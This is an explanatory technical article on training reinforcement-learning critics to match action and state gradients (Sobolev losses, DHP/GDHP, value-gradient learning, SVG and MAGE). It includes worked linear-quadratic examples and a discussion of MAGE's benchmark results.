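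Full backpropagation reached 75.0% and 92.3% on ImageNet. The combination did best, and its ImageNet results varied less between runs than those of the loss-only module. But it improved on training with the loss alone by less than one percentage point, while leaving out the loss made the results much worse. Values evidently matter a great deal even when only the derivative is used. Czarnecki and colleagues attribute the loss-only module's good results partly to the lower layers, which adapt to the module by learning a representation from which it can reduce the classification error. They suspect that this representation suits the rest of the network less well, and that the gradient term corrects this.

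### When slope data do not help

These results suggest that derivative data can only help if there are enough of them, but Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*. They studied a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay at their random initial values, so only the output weights are trained. This let them calculate the expected test error when the numbers of inputs, weights and samples are all very large. Some steps in the calculation rely on non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, which they checked against simulations.

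Slope data helped mainly when networks had few weights relative to the data. In one noise-free example with a heavily overparameterised network, slope data improved the predicted gradients only slightly and made the predicted values worse. Fisher and colleagues identified conditions under which slope data improve gradient prediction at any network size, but they found nothing better than training on values alone for predicting values with highly overparameterised networks.

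Modern critics usually have many weights, so this is a reason for caution, but the model differs from a critic in two ways. A critic's hidden layers are trained, unlike the model's. Each sample in the analysis also came with derivatives along only a few directions in a very high-dimensional space, whereas a critic for a robot with six motors could receive all six components of the action-gradient.

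### Can a network fit both at once?

The Sobolev loss is useful only if some network can make it small. Kurt Hornik proved in 1991 that networks with smooth, bounded units can approximate a function and its derivatives together to any accuracy. Czarnecki and colleagues extended the result to ReLU networks for first derivatives, if the target's derivative is continuous. The main idea is to replace a curve with short straight segments joining points on it. By the mean value theorem, each segment's slope equals the curve's slope somewhere along that segment, and the curve's slope hardly changes over a short enough segment, so the two slopes stay close.

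If the slope targets are not the derivative of the value targets, no network can match both everywhere. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the error in either the values or the slopes stays above some fixed amount. At a finite number of points, however, a ReLU network can match any values and any slopes, even contradictory ones. Their construction places a short straight piece with the required slope at each point and brings the function back to zero on both sides. If the value is 1, the slope is 0 and the straight piece extends 0.01 either way, the neighbouring pieces have slopes of +100 and −100. A network can therefore fit the training slopes perfectly and still have very wrong slopes a hundredth of a unit away, which is another case of the ripple problem.

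Whether training actually finds a network that fits is a separate matter, because the loss is not convex. Cocola and Hand (2020), in *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that it does for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, starting from random weights. The training data are *n* inputs of length 1, no two of them too close together, each with a value and its derivatives in *k* chosen directions. Only the hidden weights and biases learn, by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the hidden layer is wide enough, then with high probability the total squared error at time *t* satisfies

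$$\text{error}(t) \le e^{-\mu t}\,\text{error}(0)$$

so it shrinks to zero. The rate μ depends on the data and is at least proportional to the smallest distance between inputs, divided by n².

The theorem requires the network's width to grow at least in proportion to n⁶/μ⁴. If μ is as small as the guarantee allows, the width must grow at least as fast as n¹⁴, which means 10²⁸ hidden units for a hundred data points. Cocola and Hand expect that a finer analysis would lower this requirement. The theorem also assumes fixed targets, but bootstrapped targets change as the critic learns.

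### Rectified and smooth units

The choice of activation function matters more for fitting slopes than for fitting values. In the tanh example, the derivative of the slope with respect to *w* contained σ″. For a ReLU, σ′ is 0 or 1, and deep-learning software sets σ″ to zero. The slope term can then make the network's linear pieces steeper or flatter, but it gives no gradient to the biases, which help determine where the kinks lie, so only the value term changes the biases.

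Yuan, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Sobolev Training for Implicit Neural Representations with Approximated Image Derivatives*, found that training on slopes as well as values improved networks with ReLUs, but improved networks with smooth sine units more. Their networks map the coordinates of a pixel to its colour. They trained on one pixel in sixteen of five test images and scored the networks on the remaining pixels by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality in decibels. Since a photograph has no formula to differentiate, they estimated the slopes from differences between neighbouring pixels. Adding the slope term raised the average score from 26.59 to 28.63 with ReLUs and from 26.22 to 30.28 with sine units. The slope error also fell closer to zero with sine units.

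ReLUs also complicate the theory. Proofs that a network will do well on new data often require that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the quantity that the loss measures. The slope of a ReLU network can jump, so a loss that measures slopes may not meet this requirement. *Generalization Guarantees for Multi-Input Neural Operator Learning in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) avoids this problem for networks that take whole functions as inputs by measuring how many different patterns the slopes can form on a finite sample.

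Smooth units have the opposite weakness, since they cannot reproduce a kink exactly. Mahan, King and Cloninger (2020), in *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces*, examined what happens when such a network approaches a function that it cannot represent. Their construction uses two hidden units with activation function ρ:

$$h_n(x) = n\,\rho(x + 1/n) - n\,\rho(x)$$

As *n* grows, $h_n$ approaches the derivative ρ′. Suppose ρ is the exponential linear unit, which equals x for positive inputs and eˣ − 1 for negative ones. ρ has no kink, but ρ′ has one at zero, so no finite network of these units equals ρ′. The networks $h_n$ still come arbitrarily close to ρ′ in the Sobolev sense, meaning that their averaged errors in both value and slope shrink to zero. The set of functions a fixed architecture can represent is therefore not closed.

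But the output weights, *n* and −*n*, grow without limit. Mahan and colleagues show that some weight must always grow this way in such cases. They also trained small networks of exponential linear units on random piecewise linear functions with the Sobolev loss, and over 100 runs the errors fell quickly while the weights kept growing. Penalties that keep weights small would prevent the growth but also limit how well the network can fit. A smooth critic trained on exact slopes could face the same trade-off where the true action-value has kinks.

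### Differentiating one network or training another

Double backpropagation would be unnecessary if a second network simply output the slope. It could learn by ordinary regression on the slope targets, and in reinforcement learning an algorithm called GProp does train a separate network of this kind. With more than one action dimension, though, not every list of numbers is a possible slope. If $\psi(a)$ is the gradient of some function Q, then

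$$\frac{\partial \psi_i}{\partial a_j} = \frac{\partial \psi_j}{\partial a_i}$$

because both sides equal the same second derivative of Q. The field $\psi(a_1,a_2) = (-a_2, a_1)$ violates this condition, since the two sides are −1 and +1. An actor that followed it in small steps would go round in circles, as though every direction along the circle were uphill.

Nothing in an ordinary network with several outputs prevents such errors. *On approximating ∇f with neural networks* (Saremi, 2019) proves that a network with more than one hidden layer can satisfy the symmetry condition only if its first hidden layer represents a single feature, a severe restriction. The paper instead proposes having the network output a single number and differentiating it to get the gradient, which guarantees the symmetry. Researchers have also designed architectures that output gradients directly, and *Gradient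 Networks* (2024) compares several of these with differentiated scalar networks.

In the table's CIFAR-10 results, the differentiated loss predictor also did better than the direct design when trained on gradient targets alone, although the two modules differed in architecture too. Another advantage of a scalar network is that values and slopes share the same weights, so the value data also help train the slope. With a single action dimension, the symmetry condition always holds, and the choice depends on computation and accuracy.

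### Weighting the two terms

The choice of the weight λ depends on the units. Expressing a torque in units half as large doubles its numerical value, halves every slope with respect to it, and cuts the slope term to a quarter, while the value term stays the same.

One way to interpret λ is as a distance. Write $e(x) = m_w(x) - f(x)$ for the error, and add Gaussian noise ξ with standard deviation *h* to each component of the input. If the error is nearly linear over that distance, then

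$$\mathbb{E}\big[e(x+\xi)^2\big] \approx e(x)^2 + h^2\,\|\nabla e(x)\|^2$$

This is the Sobolev loss with λ = h², a connection that Kichler and colleagues credit to Srinivas and Fleuret. So a weight of 0.01 corresponds to fitting the values within about 0.1 of each data point. A larger weight extends each slope over a longer distance, which would be a mistake on a surface as bumpy as Ackley's.

A more practical remedy is to rescale both terms. Abbas-Turki, Chassagneux and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods in the Uncertain Volatility Model*, used it to price financial options when the volatilities and correlations of the underlying assets lie somewhere within given bounds. The actor chooses the volatilities and correlations that make the option most expensive, and the critic *V* estimates its price from the current asset prices. The derivative of *V* with respect to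 those prices indicates how much of each asset to hold as a hedge. It is a derivative with respect to the state, not the action, but the loss has the same form. With *y* as the value target, *g* as the gradient target and bars for averages over the data, it is

$$L = \frac{\overline{(V-y)^2}}{\overline{y^2}} + \eta\,\frac{\overline{\|\nabla V-g\|^2}}{\overline{\|g\|^2}}$$

The algorithm recomputes the denominators at each time step of the pricing problem and treats them as constants when it differentiates the loss. Both terms are then unitless relative errors, so η sets only their relative importance. Abbas-Turki and colleagues set η to 100. Because the errors are squared, a slope error of 1% adds as much to the loss as a value error of 10%. They also enlarged the critic's hidden layer from 32 to 256 units to help it fit both targets.

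A second estimate of the option price tests the gradients by using them as hedges. In its exact form this estimate is an upper bound on the true price, and a poor hedge makes it too high. For an option on two assets with a reference price of 13.75, the estimate was 14.49 with the Sobolev critic and 17.97 with a critic trained only on values. For the five-asset version, with a reference price of 12.64, the estimates were 13.55 and 16.13. The Sobolev critic's estimate was closer to the reference price in all six tests. Some of the remaining error comes from dividing time into steps and from an approximate search inside the calculation.

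The actor achieved nearly the same prices with either critic. It learns by proximal policy optimisation, a method for stochastic policies that uses the critic's values but not its gradients, so it could not benefit directly from the better gradients.

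## Where does a target for the slope come from?

The target for the slope is the derivative of the TD target with respect to the action. This derivative can stand in for the true slope, just as the TD target stands in for the unknown true value. However, the action affects the next state, so the derivative depends on how the environment would have responded to a slightly different action, which the agent does not observe.

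### Differentiating the TD target

Assume that the environment is deterministic, so that the next state is a function of the present state and action, $s' = f(s,a)$. The TD target is then a function of the action as well:

$$y(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_{\phi'}\big(s', \pi_{\theta'}(s')\big), \qquad s' = f(s,a)$$

A change of action alters this target in three ways. It changes the immediate reward. It changes the next state, on which the critic's estimate depends. And in a different next state the policy chooses a different next action, which changes the estimate again. The chain rule gives one term for each:

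$$\nabla_a y = \nabla_a r + \gamma \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\right)^{\!\top}\left[\nabla_{s'} Q_{\phi'} + \left(\frac{\partial \pi_{\theta'}}{\partial s'}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{a'} Q_{\phi'}\right]$$

The matrix ∂f/∂a is the dynamics Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one component of the next state changes with one component of the action. The square bracket is the total derivative of $V(s') = Q_{\phi'}(s', \pi_{\theta'}(s'))$, the value of following the policy from the next state, so the formula has a shorter form:

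$$\nabla_a y = \nabla_a r + \gamma \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla V(s')$$

This is the gradient target. If the critic in it were exact, *y* would equal the true action-value at every action, so their slopes would also be equal. With an approximate critic, the target is only an estimate, and errors in the critic's slopes at the next state carry over into the slopes it learns at the current state.

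Schramm and colleagues use this target directly in a Sobolev loss. D'Oro and Jaśkowski get the same target by differentiating the TD error with respect to the action, which gives $\nabla_a y - \nabla_a Q_\phi$. Reducing this derivative to zero makes the critic's slope match the target.

The formula contains the critic's slope with respect to both the state and the action. A loss that matches only action-gradients does not directly train the slope with respect to the state. Schramm and colleagues therefore give the critic a target for that slope too. This target uses the same formula, but with ∂f/∂s in place of ∂f/∂a and the reward's derivative taken with respect to the state. Debes and Tuytelaars leave the state target out of their main method because it adds substantially to the computation.

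### A worked example

Let the state be a position on a line and the action a move along it, so that $s' = s + a$. The reward is $-s^2 - a^2$, which penalises both distance from zero and large moves. The policy is $a = -0.5s$, which halves the distance at every step, and γ is 0.9.

Control engineers call this a linear-quadratic problem, and its value function has the form $V(s) = -Ps^2$. Following the policy from *s* earns $-1.25s^2$ immediately and leads to 0.5*s*, so

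$$P = 1.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25\,P, \qquad P \approx 1.613$$

and the value gradient is $V'(s) = -2Ps \approx -3.226\,s$.

At s = 1 the policy chooses a = −0.5 and the next state is 0.5. The dynamics Jacobian is 1, since moving a little further changes the next position by the same amount. Suppose that the critic is exact at the next state. The gradient target then has these parts:

| Part of the target | Calculation | Contribution |
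|---|---|---|
| Reward's slope | −2 × (−0.5) | +1.00 |
| Next state, with the next action held fixed | 0.9 × 1 × (−1.726) | −1.55 |
| Next action | 0.9 × 1 × (−0.5) × (−0.226) | +0.10 |
| Total | | −0.45 |

The reward's slope is positive because a smaller move is penalized less now. The two future terms, which come through the dynamics, add up to −1.45 because a smaller move leaves the agent further from zero, and they make the full slope negative. If an actor followed only the reward's slope with a step size of 0.1, its action would change from −0.5 to −0.4 and the true action-value would fall from −1.613 to −1.683. Following the full slope with the same step size would change the action to −0.545 and raise the value to −1.598.

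The term that passes through the next action is small here because the policy is already close to the best one. If the next action exactly maximised the critic's estimate, $\nabla_{a'} Q$ would be zero and so would the term. Schramm and colleagues therefore drop the term in their version of Q-learning, which has no actor and uses the best next action in the target.

### What the replay buffer lacks

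A stored transition (s, a, r, s′) records the next state that followed one action, but not how that state would have changed with the action. Automatic differentiation can't recover this from the data because the stored *r* and *s′* are fixed numbers, so the derivative it computes for the TD target with respect to the action is zero. Training the critic's slope to match that zero would flatten the critic with respect to the action and leave the actor with no gradient to follow.

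Combining transitions helps, but it requires a model. For a simulated running robot with 18 state variables and six motors, the Jacobian of the dynamics with respect to the action has 18 × 6 = 108 entries, and one transition supplies 18 numbers. The rest would have to come from neighbouring transitions, which differ in state as well as action, and separating the two effects amounts to fitting a local model of the dynamics.

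A differentiable dynamics model provides the missing derivative. It is typically a neural network that predicts *s′* from *s* and *a*. Backpropagation through the network gives its Jacobian at any state and action, including the action the actor would choose now, where the actor needs the slope. The buffer doesn't contain the reward's slope either, so the algorithm also needs a formula for the reward or a learned model of it. D'Oro and Jaśkowski's MAGE computes its targets through a learned dynamics model.

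The other source is a differentiable simulator, which returns exact Jacobians. Schramm and colleagues point out that an algorithm can store these in the replay buffer alongside the transitions. The Jacobians stay valid throughout training because the environment does not change, although each applies only to the action the agent took.

### Good predictions with a wrong Jacobian

A learned model trains on next states, but the gradient target uses its derivatives. This is the critic's problem again, one level down. In the linear-quadratic example, suppose that the model correctly predicts a next state of 0.5 at s = 1 and a = −0.5, but that its Jacobian there is 0.5 instead of 1. The gradient target becomes

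$$1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times (-1.613) \approx +0.27$$

while the true slope is −0.45. The actor would move the wrong way even though the prediction, the reward's slope and the value gradient are all exact. The target has the right sign only if the model's Jacobian is above about 0.69.

Such a model can even fit all its data perfectly. Take

$$\hat f(s,a) = 0.75\,s + 0.5\,a$$

When a = −0.5s, the model correctly predicts 0.5s, so its error is zero on every transition that the policy generates without exploration noise. State and action always change together in these data, so the data determine only their combined effect. The value gradient $V'(s)$ also depends only on that combined effect, so a critic trained with this model could learn the exact value of every state and still receive the wrong action-slope.

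Exploration noise breaks the tie. If the agent adds noise with standard deviation 0.1 to its actions, this model's predictions will typically be off by 0.05, and training can correct the error. This takes more data if the environment is also random. When the random disturbances are as large as the exploration noise, a linear model needs about 100 transitions to estimate the action's effect with a standard error of 0.1.

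Noise does not remove every error of this kind, because a flexible model can have ripples, as a critic can. The model $s + a - 0.005\sin(100(a+0.5))$ is wrong by at most 0.005 at any action, yet its Jacobian at a = −0.5 is also 0.5.

If the model's Jacobian is wrong by a matrix Δ, the gradient target is wrong by $\gamma\,\Delta^\top \nabla V(s')$, so Jacobian errors matter most where the value changes steeply with the state, for instance near a fall. D'Oro and Jaśkowski acknowledge that an approximate model adds bias to the critic, and accept this bias in order to train on slopes at all.

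### Dual heuristic programming

Training a critic on bootstrapped derivatives is older than deep learning. Paul Werbos, an early developer of backpropagation, published the idea between 1977 and 1981 and gave a later account in *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs* (1998). He started from heuristic dynamic programming (HDP), in which the critic estimates the value of a state. *The Importance of Clipping in Neurocontrol by Direct Gradient Descent* (2013) notes that HDP is equivalent to TD(0), the basic one-step form of TD learning. Werbos expected HDP to learn too slowly on large problems, so he proposed two further methods.

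In dual heuristic programming (DHP), the critic does not output a value. It outputs a vector λ(s), which estimates the derivative of the value with respect to each state variable. To get its target, Werbos differentiates the Bellman equation with respect to the state. Write $F(s) = f(s,\pi(s))$ for the next state under the policy and $\rho(s) = r(s,\pi(s))$ for the reward. Then the target is

$$\lambda^*(s) = \nabla \rho(s) + \gamma \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right)^{\!\top} \lambda(s')$$

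In the linear-quadratic example, $\rho(s) = -1.25s^2$ and $F(s) = 0.5s$. If the critic learns the value gradient in the form λ(s) = −ks, without estimating a value, each pass replaces *k* with 2.5 + 0.225*k*. Starting from zero, *k* becomes 2.5, 3.063, 3.189 and 3.218, approaching the exact 3.226.

The actor still needs a slope with respect to the action. It gets one from the model, as $\nabla_a r + \gamma\,(\partial f/\partial a)^\top \lambda(s')$, which is the gradient target again. Werbos's critics took only the state as input, and their state-gradients were enough because the model converted them into action-gradients. A critic that takes the action as an input can learn the action-gradient itself, so its actor needs no model when it is updated. Werbos mentions such action-dependent critics, but his paper concentrates on state-only critics.

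In optimal control, the components of the state-gradient are the costate variables of Pontryagin's maximum principle, which gives conditions that an optimal path must satisfy. In economics, they correspond to shadow prices, which measure the value of one more unit of something. DHP trains on a separate signal for each state variable rather than on a single number as HDP does, which is a reason to expect DHP to cope better with many variables.

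A DHP critic has the weakness of any network that outputs a gradient directly, in that its outputs need not be the gradient of any function. The second method, globalised dual heuristic programming (GDHP), avoids this. Its critic outputs a single value, and its loss combines the value error $e_0$ with the vector **e** of errors in the critic's derivatives:

$$E = \Omega_0\, e_0^2 + \mathbf{e}^\top \Omega\, \mathbf{e}$$

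This is a Sobolev loss with bootstrapped targets, proposed decades before that name was used. The matrix Ω plays the same role as the weight λ in the Sobolev loss, and can also weight each state variable according to its units. GDHP needs second-order backpropagation, and Werbos considered it far harder to implement than the other two methods. When he wrote, only Danil Prokhorov and Donald Wunsch had claimed to have a working version.

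### Value-gradient learning

In *Reinforcement Learning by Value-Gradients*, Michael Fairbank (2008) brought these ideas to reinforcement learning for a different reason. He argued that training on gradients removes the need to explore neighbouring trajectories. His main example uses almost the same dynamics as the linear-quadratic problem. An agent on a line moves by $x' = x + a$ for a fixed number of steps. It receives a reward of $-ka^2$ for each move and $-x^2$ at the end.

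Suppose the agent starts at x = √8, about 2.83, and its critic gives every state a value of −8. Moving is penalized and appears to gain nothing, so the agent stays where it is and ends with a reward of −8. Every value target equals −8, so the TD error is zero and learning stops. But with two steps and k = 1, the agent could have earned −2.67 by moving a third of the starting distance toward zero at each step.

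A gradient target reveals the mistake immediately, because the derivative of the final reward is −2x, or about −5.66, while the critic's slope is zero. Random exploration would eventually find the better trajectories too, but Fairbank notes that exploratory actions distort the value targets passed back to earlier steps. He reports that gradient training was several orders of magnitude more efficient on several problems.

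*The Local Optimality of Reinforcement Learning by Value Gradients* (Fairbank and Alonso, 2011) develops the method under the name VGL(λ). The critic outputs a value, and training matches the gradient of that value with respect to the state to a target computed backwards along a trajectory. The parameter λ sets how much the target relies on the critic's estimates. At λ = 0 the target bootstraps after one step, as in DHP, and at λ = 1 it is the gradient of the actual rewards over the rest of the trajectory. The method has no actor, because the agent uses the model to pick the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and next-state value.

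Fairbank and Alonso prove that a trajectory chosen in this way is locally extremal if the critic's gradient matches its target all along it. When actions have no limits, this means that a small change to any action has no first-order effect on the total reward. The trajectory is often locally optimal too. Correct values along a single trajectory give no such guarantee, and the critic with −8 everywhere is a counterexample.

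Fairbank draws from this the "extreme view" that only the gradients of the values matter, not the values themselves. The example of the critic shifted by a constant supports this view for the ideal solution. The view is weaker as advice on training neural networks, because Czarnecki and colleagues' synthetic-gradient modules did much worse when they learned from gradients without values.

The method also requires a differentiable reward, which excludes, for example, a reward that counts whole time steps. The theory assumes a known, deterministic model. Fairbank and Alonso regard learning a model as relatively straightforward, because the correct next states are available as training data and the dynamics are often simple laws of physics. The second point matters more, because a known form for the dynamics can determine the Jacobian. If the agent knows that $s' = s + ba$ and only *b* is unknown,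 then one correct prediction with a nonzero action fixes the Jacobian. A neural network has no such restriction, so training it on correct next states can still leave its Jacobian wrong.

### Using the model to update the actor

The name "value gradient" also covers methods that do not train the critic on gradients. *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients* (Heess, Wayne and colleagues, 2015) uses it for any method that computes the policy gradient by backpropagating through the value function, the policy and possibly a model. The number in SVG(0), SVG(1) and SVG(∞) is how many steps the algorithm differentiates through a learned model. SVG(0) uses an action-value critic and no model, while SVG(∞) uses a model for the whole trajectory and no critic.

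SVG(1) is the closest to the gradient target. Leaving aside a weight that corrects for old data, its actor update is

$$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta \left[\nabla_a r + \gamma \left(\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial a}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla \hat V(s')\right]$$

where $\hat f$ is the learned model and $\hat V$ the critic. The square bracket is the same expression as before, but SVG(1) passes it straight to the actor and never uses it to train the critic. The critic learns from the squared difference between $\hat V(s)$ and $r + \gamma \hat V(s')$, which contains only values. SVG(1) thus obtains the effect of the action from the model, but still relies on value training for an accurate $\nabla \hat V$.

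D'Oro and Jaśkowski place Model-Augmented Actor-Critic (Clavera, Fu and Abbeel, 2020) in the same family. These methods improve the policy by differentiating through the unrolled Bellman equation, but they learn the value function by standard TD. The table compares them with the earlier designs.

| Method | Critic's output | Critic trained on | Model's derivatives used to train the critic? |
|---|---|---|---|
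| HDP | Value of a state | Values | No |
| DHP | Gradient with respect to the state | State-gradients | Yes |
| GDHP | Value of a state | Values and state-gradients | Yes |
| VGL(λ) | Value of a state | State-gradients | Yes |
| SVG(1) | Value of a state | Values | No |
| MAGE | Action-value | Values and action-gradients | Yes |

The SVG experiments also give some evidence on how much a model's Jacobian errors matter. Heess and colleagues evaluate the model's derivatives at states the agent visited, instead of simulating new trajectories. For a stochastic environment, they write the next state as $f(s,a,\xi)$, where $\xi$ is noise. They infer the noise that would explain the observed transition and hold it fixed while differentiating. The model's predictions therefore never replace the observed states, and the actor's update depends on the model mainly through its Jacobians.

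In one task, a hand had to steer a ball attached to it by a spring, with a reward only after 1,000 steps. SVG(∞) learned the task easily. An otherwise identical method that differentiated along trajectories simulated by the model made little progress because prediction errors accumulated. The learned Jacobians were evidently accurate enough over 1,000 steps when evaluated at real states.

The model's gradients were not good enough for SVG(∞) when the model was much smaller. On a simulated three-link swimmer, Heess and colleagues cut the network from 20 hidden units per state variable to 10 and then to 5, and the performance of SVG(∞) dropped sharply. This fits their warning that errors in a model's gradients can compound as backpropagation multiplies one Jacobian by the next. If each factor were 5% too small, the product of 20 would be 64% too small. SVG(1), which uses only one model Jacobian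 and then relies on the critic, did as well with 5 units as with 20.

So a crude model can be good enough for one step, at least on this task. A bootstrapped gradient target also contains only one model Jacobian. But the critic's slope at the next state was learned from earlier targets computed with the same model, so errors can still accumulate through the critic.

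## How does MAGE train its critic, and what did its experiments find?

MAGE (Model-based Action-Gradient-Estimator policy optimization) is an algorithm that D'Oro and Jaśkowski built on gradient targets in 2020. Their main version is TD3 with two changes. The critic learns from transitions that a learned dynamics model generates, and its loss includes the slope of the TD error as well as the TD error.

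### One pass through the algorithm

The settings below are those for the larger benchmark tasks.

1. The agent takes one step in the real environment, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the actor's action, and stores the transition in the replay buffer.
2. After every 25 real steps, the dynamics model trains on 120 batches of 256 stored transitions. The model is an ensemble of eight neural networks, each with four hidden layers of 512 units. Given a state and an action, each network outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian distribution over the change in state. Training makes the observed changes as probable as possible under these distributions.
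3. The algorithm draws 1,024 states from the buffer. For each one it ignores the stored action and computes the action that the actor would choose now, $a = \pi_\theta(s)$.
4. It picks a network from the ensemble at random and imagines the next state, $\hat s = s + \mu(s,a) + \sigma(s,a)\,\xi$, where ξ is freshly drawn standard Gaussian noise. With ξ fixed, $\hat s$ is a differentiable function of the action.
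5. It computes the TD error of this imagined transition and differentiates it with respect to the action.
6. The weights of both critics move so as to reduce the length of that derivative plus λ times the absolute TD error.
7. On every second pass, the actor's weights move along the critic's slope, as in TD3.

Steps 3 to 7 run ten times for each real step. Over 100,000 real steps, this comes to about a million critic updates and a billion imagined transitions.

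MAGE uses the stored actions, which include exploration noise, to train the model but not to train the critic directly. Picking one of the eight networks at random gives some protection against wrong Jacobians, because errors that differ between the networks partly cancel over many updates, though an error that all eight share does not.

### The loss

With $\delta(s,a,\hat s)$ as the TD error of one imagined transition, the critic's loss is

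$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \Big\|\nabla_a\,\delta(s,a,\hat s)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\Big\| + \lambda\,\big|\delta(s,a,\hat s)\big|$$

In MAGE, λ multiplies the value term, whereas in the Sobolev loss it multiplied the derivative term, so setting λ = 0 trains the critic on slopes alone. The main experiments used λ = 0.2.

Each update differentiates twice, first with respect to the action, through the whole TD error, including the model and the critic's estimate at the next state. The second derivative is with respect to the critic's weights φ and passes only through the critic's current estimate, $Q_\phi(s,a)$, because the algorithm treats the target and its slope as constants at this stage. A reviewer of D'Oro and Jaśkowski's paper objected that the loss as written seemed to differentiate the target with respect to the weights too, which would make the loss invalid. The pseudocode avoids this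 by computing the target with a separate copy of the weights.

The linear-quadratic example shows how much each term can contribute to MAGE's loss. At s = 1 and a = −0.5, the target value was −1.613 and the target slope −0.45. Suppose the critic estimates a value of −1.5 and has a slope of +0.2. The TD error is then −0.113 and its derivative is −0.65, so the loss is 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.113, or about 0.67. The slope term makes up 97% of this loss. An ordinary TD loss would be small for this critic, even though its slope has the wrong sign.

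D'Oro and Jaśkowski derived this loss from the constrained problem of minimising the slope of the TD error while keeping the average absolute TD error below a bound. They thought exact methods for such problems would add too much computation to that already needed for the second derivatives, so they replaced the bound with a penalty. In practice they also use a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so that a few large errors do not dominate an update.

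The second differentiation roughly doubles the training time compared with the same algorithm without the slope term. TD3's twin critics add computation because each needs its own double backpropagation. Training the ensemble adds more, as it does in other model-based methods.

### Why the value term is needed

Training failed when D'Oro and Jaśkowski removed the value term from the critic's loss, even though Proposition 3.1, which bounds the error in the policy gradient by the slope error alone, seems to make that term unnecessary. They ran a version of MAGE based on DDPG on the Pendulum task with λ = 0, replacing the learned model with the exact, differentiable dynamics to rule out model error as the cause. The critic's slope rapidly shrank to almost zero at every state and action, and the actor learned nothing useful. The same settings worked once the value term was restored.

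D'Oro and Jaśkowski describe the collapsed critic as a local minimum in which training gets stuck, and say that the root cause is unknown. One reviewer found this unsatisfying because it is unclear why the combined loss should not get stuck in the same way. The reviewer argued that the evidence supports using both terms but does not show that the slope is the better objective. The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance but asked D'Oro and Jaśkowski to temper their claims for the same reason.

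One possible explanation, which is not in the paper and which its experiments do not test, comes from splitting the critic into two parts:

$$Q_\phi(s,a) = B(s) + A(s,a), \qquad B(s) = Q_\phi(s,\pi_\theta(s))$$

B is the critic's value for the policy's own action, and A is the change in value from choosing a different action. B does not depend on the action, so the critic's action-gradient is $\nabla_a A$. The gradient target still depends on B, because it contains the derivative of the next state's value under the policy, and that value is B if we ignore the small lag of the target networks.

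The slope loss fits A to a target that depends on B, but gives B no target of its own. If B is flat, the target is just the slope of the immediate reward. The critic can match this target, bring the loss to zero and stop learning, even though its slope ignores later rewards. In the standard Pendulum task, the torque penalty is only 0.001 times the torque squared, and the torque is at most 2. The slope of the immediate reward therefore never exceeds 0.004, so a critic that had learned it would look just like the collapsed one.

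The linear-quadratic example shows the same problem. Let $B(s) = -ps^2$, where the correct *p* is 1.613. At s = 1 the gradient target is 1 − 0.9*p*, which has the right sign only if *p* is above 1.11. With *p* = 0 the target is +1, and an actor that followed it would move the wrong way. The slope loss can be zero for any *p*, but value learning replaces *p* with 1.25 + 0.225*p* at each pass. If *p* starts at 0, the gradient target becomes −0.125 after one pass and −0.435 after three, close to the exact −0.45.

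On this account, the value term provides information that the slope term lacks, which would answer the reviewer's question. It would also explain why Proposition 3.1 can be correct without justifying training on slopes alone. The proposition concerns the distance to the true slope, but the loss measures the distance to a bootstrapped target. With an untrained B, the loss can be zero even when the distance to the true slope is large.

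This explanation is incomplete. It covers why nothing would prevent a collapse, but not why B would become flat in the first place. In a neural network, A and B share weights, so the slope loss does change B, though without steering it towards the right values. Schramm and colleagues give the critic targets for its state-gradients as well as its action-gradients, and together these determine the derivative of B. If the explanation is right, a critic trained on both should avoid the collapse even with no value term, which would be easy to test.

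### The benchmark comparison

The 2020 experiments covered six simulated tasks: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, a swimming robot, an arm that pushes an object (Pusher), the pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. They compared MAGE with three baselines. One of these, Dyna-TD3, is identical to MAGE except that its critic learns only from the TD error. It is named after Dyna, an older framework in which a learned model generates extra training transitions.

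| Algorithm | Critic's training data | Critic updates per real step | Slope term in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Stored transitions | 1 | No |
| High-update TD3 | Stored transitions | 10 | No |
| Dyna-TD3 | Imagined transitions | 10 | No |
| MAGE | Imagined transitions | 10 | Yes |

Each algorithm had 100,000 real steps and five runs per task. D'Oro and Jaśkowski report that MAGE learned at least as fast as every baseline on all six tasks. Dyna-TD3 showed no general advantage over high-update TD3. The extra updates sometimes hurt performance, as on Pusher, where high-update TD3 did worse than ordinary TD3.

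These baselines help separate the effect of the slope loss from that of having a model. High-update TD3 and Dyna-TD3 make the same number of updates and differ mainly in whether the critic learns from stored or imagined data. Neither was consistently better, so imagined transitions do not by themselves explain MAGE's results. MAGE and Dyna-TD3 have the same ensemble, kind of data and number of updates, so the difference between them comes from the slope term. This term changes the objective and also extracts more information from the model and the reward, because it uses their derivatives as well as the outputs that Dyna-TD3 uses.

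Dyna-TD3 is also a weak test of what value training can do. As in the frozen-actor experiment, its critic learns only from the actor's current action in each state, although here the actor changes during training, which adds some variety. Garibbo, Robeyns and Aitchison (2023), in *Taylor TD-learning*, point out that Dyna-TD3 doesn't perturb that action. The 2020 comparison did not include a fairer value-only baseline, which would use the model to predict the results of several nearby actions in each state. High-update TD3 partly addresses this because it learns from the noisy actions in the buffer, and MAGE also learned at least as fast as high-update TD3.

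Five runs are enough to detect only large differences, because the gap between two algorithms has to be about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The agreement across six tasks is therefore better evidence than any single learning curve. If MAGE and Dyna-TD3 were equally good, MAGE would come out ahead on all six only once in 64 times. However, "at least as fast" allows for ties, so the evidence is weaker than six clear wins. The plotted curves might also hide a short collapse in performance, because D'Oro and Jaśkowski tested the actor every 1,000 steps and averaged over 25 consecutive tests, a quarter of the whole run.

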